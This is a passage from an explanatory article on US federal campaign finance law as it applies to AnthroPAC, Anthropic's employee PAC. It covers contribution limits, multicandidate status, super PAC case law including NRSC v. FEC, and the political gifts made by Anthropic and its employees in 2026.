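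The Examiner also got the period wrong. The $5,000 limit applies to each calendar year, so a donor can give a long-established company PAC $10,000 over a two-year election cycle. AnthroPAC's donors could give only in 2026 during the 2025–2026 cycle, but each may give another $5,000 from 1 January 2027.

Employees can also give directly to candidates' campaigns, under a separate limit. An individual may give each candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election together, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. These gifts don't count toward the $5,000 limit on giving to AnthroPAC, so an engineer could lawfully give the maximum to the PAC and to ten congressional campaigns in the same year, for a total of $75,000.

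The engineer could not use AnthroPAC to get around the limit on direct gifts, though. Suppose the engineer has already given a candidate $7,000 and then gives AnthroPAC $5,000, knowing that the PAC will pass a substantial portion of it to the same candidate. According to the FEC's *Contribution limits*, the gift to AnthroPAC also counts toward the engineer's limit for that candidate. Ordinary gifts to AnthroPAC are unlikely to cause this problem, because a $3,500 gift to one candidate uses only about $43 of each $5,000 donation when spread evenly over everything the PAC raised.

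### The limits for 2025–26

The FEC calls a PAC that has passed the three tests a "multicandidate committee." The table shows how that status changes the limits on AnthroPAC's giving.

| Gift | Before multicandidate status | After | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person to AnthroPAC | $5,000 | $5,000 | Calendar year |
| AnthroPAC to a candidate | $3,500 | $5,000 | Each election |
| AnthroPAC to another PAC | $5,000 | $5,000 | Calendar year |
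| AnthroPAC to a national party committee | $44,300 | $15,000 | Calendar year |
| AnthroPAC to a state party and its local committees, combined | $10,000 | $5,000 | Calendar year |

The change raises the most AnthroPAC can give a candidate by $1,500 per election, but cuts the most it can give a national party committee by almost two-thirds. Each party has three of these committees, one for the party as a whole, one for Senate races and one for House races, and each has its own limit. The committees may also keep extra accounts for buildings and for recounts and other legal proceedings, and the main committee may keep one for the presidential convention. The limit for each of those accounts drops from $132,900 to $45,000 a year.

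A PAC can't decline multicandidate status to keep the higher limits on giving to parties, because the new limits apply as soon as it meets the requirements. To avoid the status, it would have to deliberately leave a requirement unmet, for example by giving to no more than four candidates.

The advantage in giving to candidates is also shrinking, because the FEC adjusts the $3,500 and $44,300 limits for inflation every two years while the $5,000 and $15,000 limits stay fixed. The limit on what individuals can give a candidate, which also applies to newer PACs, was $3,300 in the previous cycle, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). If it keeps rising by $200 each time, it will pass $5,000 in 2041, and multicandidate status will then be only a disadvantage.

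### How the per-election limit works

Primary, general, runoff and special elections each have a separate limit. A new PAC could therefore give $7,000 to a candidate who runs in a primary and a general election, and another $3,500 if the primary goes to a runoff. The separate limits apply even if the candidate has no opponent.

A candidate who loses the primary doesn't get a separate $5,000 limit for the general election. If AnthroPAC had given such a candidate $7,000 before the primary, half for each election, the campaign would have 60 days to refund the $3,500 meant for the general election or get permission to count it toward something else.

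The PAC can specify in writing, for example on the check, which election a gift is for. Without a designation, the gift counts toward the candidate's next election. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, isn't up for reelection until 2028, so an undesignated gift to Schumer in 2026 counts toward the 2028 primary.

The date the donor gives up control of the money, not the date it arrives, determines which election an undesignated gift counts toward. If AnthroPAC mails a check the day before the general election and the campaign receives it three days later, the check still counts toward the general election.

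In-kind gifts count toward the limit at their normal price. If AnthroPAC paid a $1,000 catering bill for a campaign, it could give that campaign only $2,500 more for the same election under the lower limit.

### The six-month rule

According to the FEC's *Qualifying as a multicandidate committee (SSF)*, a connected PAC qualifies once it has been registered for at least six months, received contributions from more than 50 people and contributed to at least five federal candidates. The five contributions can be of any size.

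AnthroPAC registered on 3 April 2026, so it could not qualify before 3 October, one month before the election. It easily passed the other tests, because the 51 people who had given $5,000 by mid-October were enough by themselves to meet the donor requirement, and it had supported far more than five candidates.

If a company that already has a PAC sets up a second one, the new PAC immediately takes on the older one's multicandidate status, but the two share a single $5,000 limit per candidate. AnthroPAC was Anthropic's first PAC, so it had to wait for that status.

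A PAC gets multicandidate status automatically when it qualifies. If AnthroPAC qualified on 3 October, its treasurer had until 13 October to notify the FEC on Form 1M. The PAC must also tell each campaign of its status in writing when it contributes, and tick a box on the summary page of every later report. A Form 1M from AnthroPAC would confirm when its limits changed.

Until then, AnthroPAC could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, and its gifts fit that limit well. Of the 81 candidates on Transformer's list, 25 got exactly $3,500 and only one got more. Another 22 got $2,500, and 33 got $2,000 or less. Nobody got $3,000, which would be odd if AnthroPAC had been free to choose any round number.

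In principle, AnthroPAC could have given some of these candidates $7,000. But Transformer reported in late May that the PAC had not yet picked any candidates, and by then many states had already held their primaries. For candidates in those states, only the general election limit was left.

AnthroPAC's gifts to parties are harder to explain. Before 3 October, it gave $15,000 to each of the two parties' Senate and House campaign committees, four in all. That is the maximum for a multicandidate committee, but as a newer PAC, AnthroPAC could have given each of them $44,300, or $177,200 in total instead of $60,000. It may have just copied the amount that established PACs give, but then it would presumably have given its favorite candidates $5,000 as well. The lower limit on a newer PAC's gifts to candidates is the most likely reason that it didn't.

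But AnthroPAC also gave $3,500 each to six other PACs and fundraising committees, even though the limit on gifts to a PAC was $5,000 throughout. So $3,500 may have become a standard amount that it gave even when the law allowed more.

AnthroPAC's giving after 3 October is a better test, because it could then have given another $1,500 to any candidate who had received $3,500 for the general election. Giving that to all 25 would have cost $37,500, and AnthroPAC had $82,268 in the bank on 14 October. Transformer's list shows no candidate with a total of $5,000, so if AnthroPAC did give any of them the extra $1,500, it probably did so after the period the list covers.

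### Two entries that don't fit

Two recipients on Transformer's list seem to have received more than the law allows. Each case has possible innocent explanations, but the list alone doesn't show which is right.

The first is James Risch, a Republican senator from Idaho who ran for reelection in 2026. AnthroPAC's two payments to Risch total $7,500. Even with multicandidate status, the PAC could give him only $5,000 for the general election, so some of the money would have to count toward a different election. Idaho had held its primary in May, and a campaign may accept contributions for a past primary only up to the amount of its remaining debts from that primary.

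Even then, the amounts don't quite fit under the lower limit, which would allow at most $7,000 for two payments, each for a different election. To exceed that, AnthroPAC would have needed to make one of the payments after it gained multicandidate status or divide the money among three elections. Alternatively, Transformer may have counted a payment to a related committee, which has its own limit, as a payment to Risch's campaign.

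The second is FONGRESS PAC, whose name suggests a connection to Representative Vince Fong of California. The list shows $3,500 payments on 25 August and 18 September. One PAC can give another at most $5,000 a year, so the $7,000 total would be $2,000 over the limit. Designating the payments for different elections wouldn't avoid the problem, because this limit doesn't depend on elections.

Two identical $3,500 payments 24 days apart look like a lost check and its replacement, or one payment that the tracker counted twice. Either explanation would mean that AnthroPAC spent about $3,419 on something the lists leave out, because the listed gifts exceed its total spending by only $81. Bank and payment processing fees could account for that amount, so I wouldn't rule out either one.

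AnthroPAC may also have made a mistake. A campaign that receives too much isn't allowed to keep the excess, and the FEC has procedures for returning it or assigning it to another election. The agency urges PACs to designate their gifts in writing, partly because undesignated ones can look excessive in reports when they aren't. Until AnthroPAC's own filings clarify the two entries, the entries are weak evidence that it broke a limit, and Risch's $7,500 is weak evidence that Risch was its favorite candidate.

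### What the limits add up to

Two hundred employees would each have to give the $5,000 maximum to match a single $1 million gift to a super PAC, like the one from Dario Amodei. Matching the $40 million that, by Transformer's count, Anthropic has given to the nonprofit Public First Action would take 8,000 employees. By mid-October, AnthroPAC had raised the equivalent of about 81 maximum gifts, or 1% of that $40 million.

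The limit on outgoing money matters more in any single race. Anthropic employees personally gave $263,000 to the campaign of Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who was the main author of New York's AI safety law. AnthroPAC gave Bores nothing, and it could have given at most $3,500 for the primary, about one seventy-fifth of what the employees gave. Employees who give through the PAC share its single contribution limit, rather than each having their own as they do when they give directly. A connected PAC is therefore better suited to giving modest amounts to many members of Congress than to deciding one election.

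These sums are still worth more to a candidate than the comparison with super PACs suggests. Political professionals call money given directly to a campaign "hard money", and the campaign can spend it on whatever it needs most, including staff and rallies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded before outside groups start spending. An outside group can also embarrass the candidate it is trying to help. But $3,500 is a small part of a congressional campaign's budget.

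### What *NRSC v. FEC* changed

In *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The ruling came on 30 June 2026, during AnthroPAC's first election season, but it didn't change any number in the table above.

Federal law lets a political party coordinate spending with a candidate in a general election, such as by paying for an ad the candidate's staff helped write. This spending doesn't count toward the contribution limits, but it used to have its own limits, which depended on the office and the size of the voting-age population. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's campaign arm for Senate races, challenged those limits in 2022 along with its House counterpart, J.D. Vance and another Republican politician.

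A federal appeals court upheld the limits in 2024 because it had to follow *Colorado II*, a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court had upheld them. The Supreme Court then overruled *Colorado II* 6–3 in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court opens floodgates to more coordinated campaign spending*.

*Colorado II* relied partly on the risk that donors would gain undue influence over politicians. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Court no longer accepts this as a reason to limit political money. The government may target only quid pro quo corruption, meaning contributions in exchange for official acts, or its appearance.

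The older decision had also rested on the risk of evasion. A donor who had given a candidate the maximum could give the party a much larger sum, and the party could spend it together with the candidate. The majority answered that other rules already deal with this. The law limits direct gifts to candidates, requires parties and candidates to disclose their money, and treats a gift earmarked for a candidate but sent through a party as a gift to that candidate.

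The Court struck down one set of limits partly because the limits on gifts to candidates remain in place. Someone could still use the Court's narrow definition of corruption to challenge the candidate limits in a later case, but they would have to explain what else would prevent the evasion that worried the Court in 2001.

The ruling affects how a party can spend the money AnthroPAC gives it. *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*, an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, confirms that individuals and PACs may give parties the same amounts as before. But the NRSC can now put AnthroPAC's $15,000 toward an ad it plans with a senator's campaign, with no cap on its total coordinated spending. *NRSC v. FEC* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, suggests that this may make parties more attractive to donors.

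AnthroPAC still can't choose which candidate its money to the NRSC supports. If it gave the NRSC $15,000 with instructions to spend it on one candidate, the whole amount would count as a contribution to that candidate, which is three times the $5,000 limit even for a multicandidate committee.

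## What a super PAC is, and why AnthroPAC cannot become one

Federal law caps contributions to AnthroPAC because it gives money to candidates. A super PAC may not give candidates anything, so the government may not cap contributions to it. This arrangement came from two court decisions and two FEC opinions in the first seven months of 2010, not from a vote in Congress. Those rulings relied on a distinction the Supreme Court had drawn in 1976.

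### Giving and spending

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions to candidates but struck down limits on what individuals may spend on their own political advocacy.

Part of the reason was free speech. A check to a senator shows that the donor supports the senator but not why, so limiting its size restricts the donor's speech only slightly. A limit on advertising restricts speech more, because it reduces how much someone can say and how many people will hear it.

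The other part was corruption. A candidate may promise a favor in return for a large contribution, but such a deal is harder to make if the spender and the candidate never talk. The Court didn't rule out that independent spending could corrupt politicians. As Chief Judge Sentelle pointed out in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), it found only that such spending did "not presently appear" to be as dangerous as large contributions.

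*Citizens United v. FEC* settled that question in January 2010. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had produced a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. The Court considered the film essentially a feature-length negative ad, and federal law prohibited corporations from funding such ads with treasury money. The justices struck down the prohibition, ruling that independent expenditures, even by corporations, do not cause corruption or the appearance of corruption.

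To reach that conclusion, the Court had to define corruption narrowly. Some earlier decisions had treated the influence and access that large donations can buy as corruption. The Court now limited it to exchanging money for political favors, so a senator isn't corrupt in this sense just for always taking a big spender's calls.

The next case was about paying for someone else's ads. David Keating ran a small nonprofit association called SpeechNow.org, which planned ads against two incumbents in the 2008 elections. The ads would have cost about $12,000 to make and $400,000 to air. Five people were ready to give $121,700 in total, $110,000 of it from Fred Young. Under the $5,000 limit on gifts to a PAC, the same five could have given only $15,200, and the ads never ran.

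Two months after *Citizens United*, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the contribution limit could not apply to SpeechNow. Sentelle reasoned that if independent spending can't corrupt a candidate, neither can a contribution that pays for it. The government therefore had no valid reason to restrict the donors' free speech.

The court still required SpeechNow to register with the FEC and report its donors, because voters have an interest in knowing who pays for political ads. It also limited its ruling to individuals' gifts to a group that makes only independent expenditures. Brett Kavanaugh, one of the nine judges, wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *NRSC v. FEC* 16 years later.

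### How companies came in

Commonsense Ten, a newly registered PAC, asked the FEC whether it could take unlimited sums from companies, unions and other PACs as well as from individuals. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2010-11* (2010) said it could. Companies could already spend unlimited sums on their own ads, and individuals could pool unlimited sums in a committee like SpeechNow, so the FEC concluded that companies could contribute to such a committee too. Anyone whose plans are the same in all material respects may rely on an advisory opinion, so other super PACs could then raise money the same way.

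On the same day, the FEC answered the Club for Growth, a 501(c)(4) organization that already had a connected PAC and wanted a second committee that would make only independent expenditures. *Advisory Opinion 2010-09* (2010) allowed the Club to set one up, even though its president would be the treasurer of both committees. The new committee would not be a separate segregated fund, so it could ask the general public for money, but it had to report any overhead paid by the Club as a contribution.

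The FEC approved the two opinions 5–1, according to the Institute for Free Speech's *FEC frees indy groups to spend in 2010*. Walther (2010), in *Statement of Commissioner Steven T. Walther*, accepted that Commonsense Ten could take unlimited contributions from individuals, but not from companies, unions or other PACs. No court had struck down the ban on corporate contributions to PACs, and Walther didn't think the FEC should use an advisory opinion to tell a committee to ignore a statute. The Campaign Legal Center also pointed out that the ban was still in force.

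That objection to the procedure is fair, but the majority's substantive reasoning is hard to fault for anyone who accepts *Citizens United*. If a company may buy a $1 million ad itself, giving a group $1 million to buy the same ad adds no obvious risk of corruption.

Walther was more concerned about the Club for Growth because its new committee would share a parent organization and a treasurer with a PAC that gave money to candidates. He doubted that the committee would be as well insulated from corruption as SpeechNow.

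The FEC's registration form did not yet have a box for super PACs, so the agency drafted a letter for new ones to attach. In the letter, the treasurer promises not to use the committee's unlimited funds for contributions, "whether direct, in-kind, or via coordinated communications". AnthroPAC raises money mainly to make contributions, so its treasurer could not honestly make that promise.

### The argument, step by step

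The case for super PACs, and for treating AnthroPAC differently, has four steps:

1. The government may limit political giving only to prevent corruption, meaning favors in exchange for money, or the appearance of it.
2. Independent spending neither corrupts candidates nor appears to.
3. A gift to a committee that only spends independently therefore can't corrupt candidates either, and the government may not limit it.
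4. AnthroPAC gives money to candidates, so step 3 doesn't protect gifts to it, and the $5,000 limit stands.

The Supreme Court reaffirmed step 1 in *NRSC v. FEC* in June 2026, so it is secure as law. Three justices strongly disagreed with the result. The ABA Journal quotes Elena Kagan's warning that donors can now give a party up to $500,000 to pay a candidate's bills, even though they can give the candidate only $7,000 directly.

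Step 1 applies only to limits on money. Courts accept other reasons for disclosure rules, including the public's interest in knowing who funds political messages.

Step 4 needs its own support, because a PAC that gives a little to candidates could still spend most of its money independently. The Supreme Court provided that support in 1981, when it upheld the $5,000 limit on contributions to multicandidate PACs. In *Stop This Insanity, Inc. Employee Leadership Fund v. Federal Election Commission*, Judge Howell quotes Justice Harry Blackmun's description of such PACs as "essentially conduits for contributions to candidates".

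Without the limit on donations to AnthroPAC, a donor who had already given the legal maximum to 200 candidates could also give AnthroPAC $1 million. Once AnthroPAC had multicandidate status, it could pass another $5,000 to each of those candidates. This is a good reason to limit the money that AnthroPAC passes on to candidates, but a weaker reason to limit money that a PAC keeps in a separate account for its own ads.

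### How independent is independent spending?

Step 2 depends on the spender acting independently of the candidate. If they coordinate on an ad, its cost counts as an in-kind contribution to the candidate. A super PAC would break the law by making such a contribution, while AnthroPAC would have to count it toward its contribution limit for that candidate.

An ad doesn't have to involve a secret agreement to count as coordinated. In the Club for Growth opinion, the FEC listed several kinds of contact that the Club's new committee would have to avoid:

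- The campaign asks for an ad or suggests one, or agrees to an ad that the committee has suggested.
- The candidate or campaign is materially involved in the committee's ad.
- The two sides have a substantial discussion about the ad, or about the campaign's plans or needs.

Sharing a vendor with a campaign is another risk. An ad can count as coordinated if the agency that makes it worked for the candidate in the previous 120 days and uses important information about the campaign's plans. An agency may still work for both the candidate and the ad's sponsor if it sets up a firewall, a written policy that keeps the people working for one client from passing information to those working for the other. The FEC considers a firewall sufficient but doesn't require one.

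The rules generally don't cover information from public sources, which leaves a large gap. Campaigns exploit it by using their own websites to post the messages they want to see in ads, often inside a red box. Friendly super PACs can then learn what the candidate wants without speaking to the campaign.

Even without such hints, a candidate may be grateful for the help. Brendan Steinhauser, the political strategist who spoke to Transformer, would "love to see two or three or four million" in outside support for a congressional race. The FEC argued in the SpeechNow case that such gratitude gives donors preferential access to politicians and undue influence over them. Sentelle replied that the argument plainly had no merit after *Citizens United*, whatever its merits before.

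The public seems to side with the FEC. Howell cites a 2012 Brennan Center for Justice poll in which 77% of respondents agreed that members of Congress are more likely to serve a group that spends millions to elect them than to serve the public.

Step 2 is therefore true largely because of how the Court defines corruption. In 1976 the justices treated the danger of independent spending as a factual question whose answer might change with new evidence, but in 2010 they settled it as a matter of law, so evidence that spending buys access or gratitude can't change the result.

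*NRSC v. FEC* lifted limits on coordinated spending only for political parties. Akin Gump notes that the ruling did not affect other existing restrictions, so a super PAC still may not plan an ad with a campaign.

### Why AnthroPAC can't open an unlimited account

The two-account model of the hybrid PAC comes from *Carey v. FEC* (2011). The National Defense PAC, founded by retired rear admiral James Carey, supported veterans running for federal office. It wanted a second account for independent expenditures and had a donor willing to give $1,300 more than the $5,000 limit.

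The court ruled in the PAC's favor at an early stage. According to the FEC's summary of the case, the government had not adequately explained why two separate bank accounts wouldn't serve the same purpose as two PACs. After settling, the FEC (2011) announced in October that it would let any nonconnected PAC use two accounts. The PAC has to keep the accounts separate, and each account has to pay a share of the overhead that closely matches its share of the activity. If ads make up 80% of a hybrid PAC's activity, the unlimited account pays about 80% of the rent.

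AnthroPAC can't rely on this policy because it is a connected PAC. In 2012 an Arizona nonprofit called Stop This Insanity, Inc. sought permission for its connected PAC to open an account that could accept unlimited contributions. The FEC's commissioners split 3–3, which left the group without permission, so it sued. Howell dismissed the case that November.

Howell was skeptical of hybrid PACs in general, reasoning that the public won't see a PAC's ads as independent if the PAC also gives money to the candidate they support, however carefully it separates its bank accounts. The same managers can run both accounts. Howell therefore upheld the $5,000 limit for a connected PAC that both gives to candidates and runs ads.

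Howell also worried that a company allowed to solicit the general public for its PAC could reach its own hourly staff through television and direct mail as often as it liked. That would make the limit of two mailings a year pointless.

The D.C. Circuit affirmed the dismissal in 2014, focusing mainly on whom the PAC could ask for money. Brown (2014), in *Stop This Insanity Inc Employee Leadership Fund v. Federal Election Commission*, began by noting that the group could run ads without its PAC, because *Citizens United* had freed the corporation to spend as much as it liked on them. The group had chosen to use the more restricted PAC instead, and Brown rejected the idea of "a constitutional right to do things the hard way".

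Brown also saw the restrictions as one side of a trade. A company may pay its connected PAC's overhead without disclosing the cost, and in return the PAC may solicit only a limited group. Stop This Insanity wanted to keep the secrecy and solicit everyone. No PAC could do both, since even hybrid PACs have to disclose who pays for their overhead.

Courts apply their strictest test to the government's reasons for limiting independent spending, but Brown applied a milder one because a rule about whom a PAC may ask for money doesn't limit how much the PAC may spend. Under that test, the public's interest in knowing who is trying to influence its vote was enough to justify the rule. The group replied only that preventing quid pro quo corruption is the sole valid reason for regulating political money. Brown called this "hardly a response at all".

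No judge dissented. Sentelle, who had written the SpeechNow opinion, agreed with the result but didn't join Brown's reasoning or explain why.

### The case against the ruling

Stop This Insanity, Inc. asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the government may restrict political speech for the sake of disclosure when a narrower remedy is available. The obvious narrower remedy would let the PAC solicit everyone for its unlimited account but require it to disclose who paid for the fundraising. The FEC had already set almost exactly those terms for the Club for Growth's second committee.

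Brown's first reason is also open to criticism. Under the First Amendment, the government normally has to justify restricting speech, and speakers don't have to justify how they choose to speak. The corporation was free to buy ads itself, which shows that the restriction did little harm, but not that it did any good.

Howell's concern about appearances has a different weakness. It applies almost as well to two committees with the same parent and treasurer, an arrangement the FEC allows. Howell noted that Stop This Insanity could set up a second PAC only for independent expenditures. Voters who saw the ads probably wouldn't notice whether the money came from a second account or a second committee.

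These are good objections, but the ruling stands. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 12 January 2015, according to the FEC.

The ruling may not cover every plan. If AnthroPAC opened an unlimited account, asked only Anthropic's restricted class to fund it, and disclosed all the overhead, Brown's objections to secret fundraising from the general public would no longer apply. Howell's decision on the $5,000 limit would still count against the plan, although a district judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. AnthroPAC would risk a penalty if it went ahead without approval from the FEC or a court.

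AnthroPAC would have to give up even more to become a super PAC outright. It would have to stop giving to candidates, who have received almost all the money it has spent. It would also stop being a separate segregated fund, so it would have to report any overhead that Anthropic paid. A company that wants both kinds of committee is better off registering a second one, as the Club for Growth did, than converting the first.

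### Ads that AnthroPAC could buy

Political committees other than super PACs can also make unlimited independent expenditures from their own funds, as the FEC confirmed in its Commonsense Ten opinion. AnthroPAC could have spent all of the $82,268 it had in the bank on 14 October on a single ad for one senator, as long as it didn't coordinate with the campaign.

AnthroPAC would have to pay for its ads out of capped gifts, while a super PAC could get all the money from one donor. By mid-October, AnthroPAC had raised $403,937, slightly less than the cost of the ads that SpeechNow planned in 2008, which was about $412,000.

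AnthroPAC could also give all its money to a super PAC, because the usual $5,000 limit on gifts from one PAC to another doesn't apply if the recipient makes only independent expenditures.

### What each kind of money is good for

Brown described connected PACs as a relic that still works. Companies once needed them to run election ads but no longer do. The PACs' remaining advantage is that they can give money directly to candidates.

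Campaigns value that money because they control how to spend it. Super PACs had put $25 million into races involving AI policy by late May 2026, according to Transformer, but a super PAC spends part of its money on its own staff, who are often highly paid. It can spend the rest only on ads and other advocacy that the campaign had no say in.

A campaign can also buy more advertising than a super PAC can with the same money. In the 60 days before a general election, broadcasters have to charge candidates their lowest rate for an ad slot. Super PACs have no right to that rate and often pay much more.

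Super PAC spending can provoke a backlash too. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants faster AI development, spent millions against the congressional candidate Alex Bores. Transformer reports that this encouraged other wealthy interests to spend millions supporting him. Help from outside groups can also hurt a candidate. Bores's opponents used Public First's support to portray him as beholden to billionaires.

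The main argument for super PACs is how much they can spend. Matching that $25 million would take more than 7,000 checks of $3,500. Even if a campaign could buy three times as much advertising per dollar as a super PAC, a $3,500 check would buy only as much as $10,500 of super PAC money. A super PAC that spent $1 million on the race would still buy about 95 times as much advertising as that check.

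Although *NRSC v. FEC* may shift some money to parties, Skadden expects super PACs and 501(c)(4) organizations to remain popular.

Direct contributions can compete with a super PAC's spending when hundreds of people each give the maximum to the same campaign. A single check from AnthroPAC is more likely to earn some goodwill and perhaps a meeting, neither of which is corruption under *Citizens United*.

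## Anthropic's company money and its employees' super PAC gifts

Anthropic and its staff put money into politics through three channels in 2026, of which AnthroPAC was the smallest. The company gave $40 million of treasury money to the nonprofit Public First Action. Seven employees gave about $4.15 million of their own money to super PACs. AnthroPAC had raised about $404,000 by mid-October, so each channel was roughly a tenth the size of the one before.

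| Channel | Whose money | Total | Limit per donor | What it may pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to Public First Action | Anthropic's | $40 million | None | Public education and policy work but no election spending, according to Anthropic |
| Gifts to super PACs | Seven employees' | $4.15 million | None | Ads for or against candidates, but no gifts to them |
| AnthroPAC | Employees' | $404,000 | $5,000 a year | Gifts to candidates, parties and other PACs, and ads |

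The names of the two larger channels are easy to confuse. Public First Action is a nonprofit, and Public First is a super PAC in the same network.

### The company's gifts and their restriction

Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million on 12 February and listed policies it wanted the group to promote, including transparency rules for AI developers and export controls on AI chips. The announcement mentioned no restriction on the money. Many reporters assumed it was for candidates, as in Bloomberg Government's headline the same day, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

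Two months later, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had previously disclosed this restriction, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law on political money from government contractors.

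Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and this time published the restriction. Anthropic (2026) wrote that both gifts "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at the federal, state or local level. That is broader than the April wording, which covered only federal elections.

A 501(c)(4) can still spend the restricted money on many things, including issue ads, which promote a policy without telling people how to vote. A few days before the second gift, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

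Some issue ads come close to campaigning. Transformer describes one from Public First Action that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him and urge him to support AI safeguards. The ad may not count as political activity under tax rules, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote, but it could still improve viewers' opinion of Gottheimer in an election year. Nobody outside the group knows whether Anthropic's money paid for it, and Anthropic's statement doesn't define influencing an election.

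### One nonprofit, three super PACs

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched the Public First network in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on an independent tracker of political money, shows Public First Action as the parent of three super PACs:

- Public First is the lead super PAC and is not tied to either party.
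- Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Carson leads it.
- Defending Our Values PAC mostly supports Republicans, and Stewart leads it.

From April to June 2026, the nonprofit Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First, another super PAC, gave Jobs and Democracy a further $3.3 million. Public First reported no independent expenditures in the first half of the year, so it effectively collected large gifts for its affiliates to spend.

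Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) describes the network's PACs as giving money to candidates, but super PACs may not do that and instead buy ads about candidates. As of mid-2026, Citation Needed counted $23.3 million in such spending by the network across 14 races, more than half of it supporting Alex Bores in New York.

Critics doubt that the restriction means much because the same organization that took Anthropic's money was paying for election ads through its super PACs. On 24 February, 12 days after Anthropic announced its first gift, Public First Action gave Public First $1 million.

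Public First Action probably didn't need Anthropic's money for those transfers. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the group had raised $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million. Other donors would then have supplied about $60 million, far more than the network had spent on elections. But the group doesn't have to name its donors or show whose money paid for what, so outsiders can't check.

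Even if the group follows the restriction exactly, Anthropic's gifts can let it spend more on elections. Lawyers usually interpret the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election activity as less than half of its spending. Suppose such a group has $30 million from other donors. It can spend just under $15 million on elections. If Anthropic adds $20 million for education, the limit rises by $10 million, to just under $25 million, and the group can cover all of its election spending with the other donors' money.

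Transformer made almost the opposite complaint in April, arguing that the silence about the restriction let Public First look like a well-funded rival to Leading the Future when Anthropic's money couldn't pay for election ads. Transformer worried that the group might turn out to be a "paper tiger". Politicians might have supported AI rules believing that Anthropic would help them win.

By 6 November, PACs that favor stricter AI rules had spent $44.4 million and those on the industry's side $27.9 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The $44.4 million includes groups outside the Public First network. The fear that AI safety advocates would be badly outspent therefore did not come true. The criticism about disclosure is better founded, since Anthropic could have corrected the early news reports the day they appeared.

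Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic's gifts with those from OpenAI and several wealthy individuals, for a total of over $180 million, and calls them an open effort to elect sympathetic candidates. That description fits Leading the Future's donors well, but it fits Anthropic's $40 million only if the restriction is meaningless, which the public evidence doesn't show.

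Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its business. Anthropic denied this in February, arguing that the policies would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. The policies could still give Anthropic an advantage if its competitors found the rules harder to meet.

### What employees gave themselves

Amodei's $1 million carried no restriction like the company's. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) calls it a personal donation that Public First could use for or against candidates. Public First's report for April to June lists six donors who named Anthropic as their employer:

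| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 4 May | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | 8 June | $999,900 |
| Jan Leike | 8 June | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | 10 June | $250,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | 11 June | $500,000 |
| Adam Jermyn | 22 June | $5,000 |
| Total | | $3,154,900 |

Public First raised $3,410,150 that quarter, so people at Anthropic supplied more than 92% of it. The rest was $250,000 from an engineer at Google DeepMind, $5,000 from an OpenAI employee and $250 from small donors.

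Some press totals are lower. Axios reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had together given "more than $2 million", but it listed Amodei's gift separately. Without that gift, the filing shows $2,409,900 from employees of the three companies, so the two figures are probably consistent. A reader who took the Axios figure as the total would miss about $1 million.

According to the filing, four Anthropic employees gave $2,149,900 between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June, Public First transferred $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was spending heavily to help Bores win a primary later that month. Given the timing, the donors may well have had that race in mind, though the filing doesn't record their reasons.

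Employees also gave to other super PACs. Transformer's list for mid-October includes $100,000 to Jobs and Democracy, $105,000 to Defending Our Values, and $790,000 to Dream NYC, an ally of the Public First network. The Dream NYC money apparently all came from one researcher, Daniel Ziegler. Altogether, employees made 15 contributions to super PACs, totaling about $4.15 million, and 384 contributions to AnthroPAC, totaling $360,074.

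Leike, a manager on Anthropic's technical staff, gave to both kinds of committee. Public First received $400,000, and AnthroPAC received $5,000, the legal maximum for the year.

Only the smaller gift, Leike's $5,000 to AnthroPAC, could go to candidates' campaigns. AnthroPAC could, for example, give $2,500 to each of two congressional campaigns. Public First passed nearly all the money it raised that quarter to Jobs and Democracy, which could buy ads supporting Bores but couldn't donate to his campaign.

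Leike also gave $100,000 to each of Public First's two affiliates, for a total of $600,000 to the network's super PACs, more than AnthroPAC had raised from all its donors. Jermyn is the exception among the six, with $5,000 to Public First and $5,000 to AnthroPAC. The cap doesn't affect a donor giving that much, so the choice between committees depends only on how each will use the money.

### Could Anthropic have funded a super PAC?

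Most companies may give unlimited sums to super PACs, but federal contractors may not give them anything. Section 30119 of title 52 of the U.S. Code bans contractors from contributing to candidates, parties and political committees, and from giving to anyone else "for any political purpose or use". Part 115 of the FEC's regulations sets out the details.

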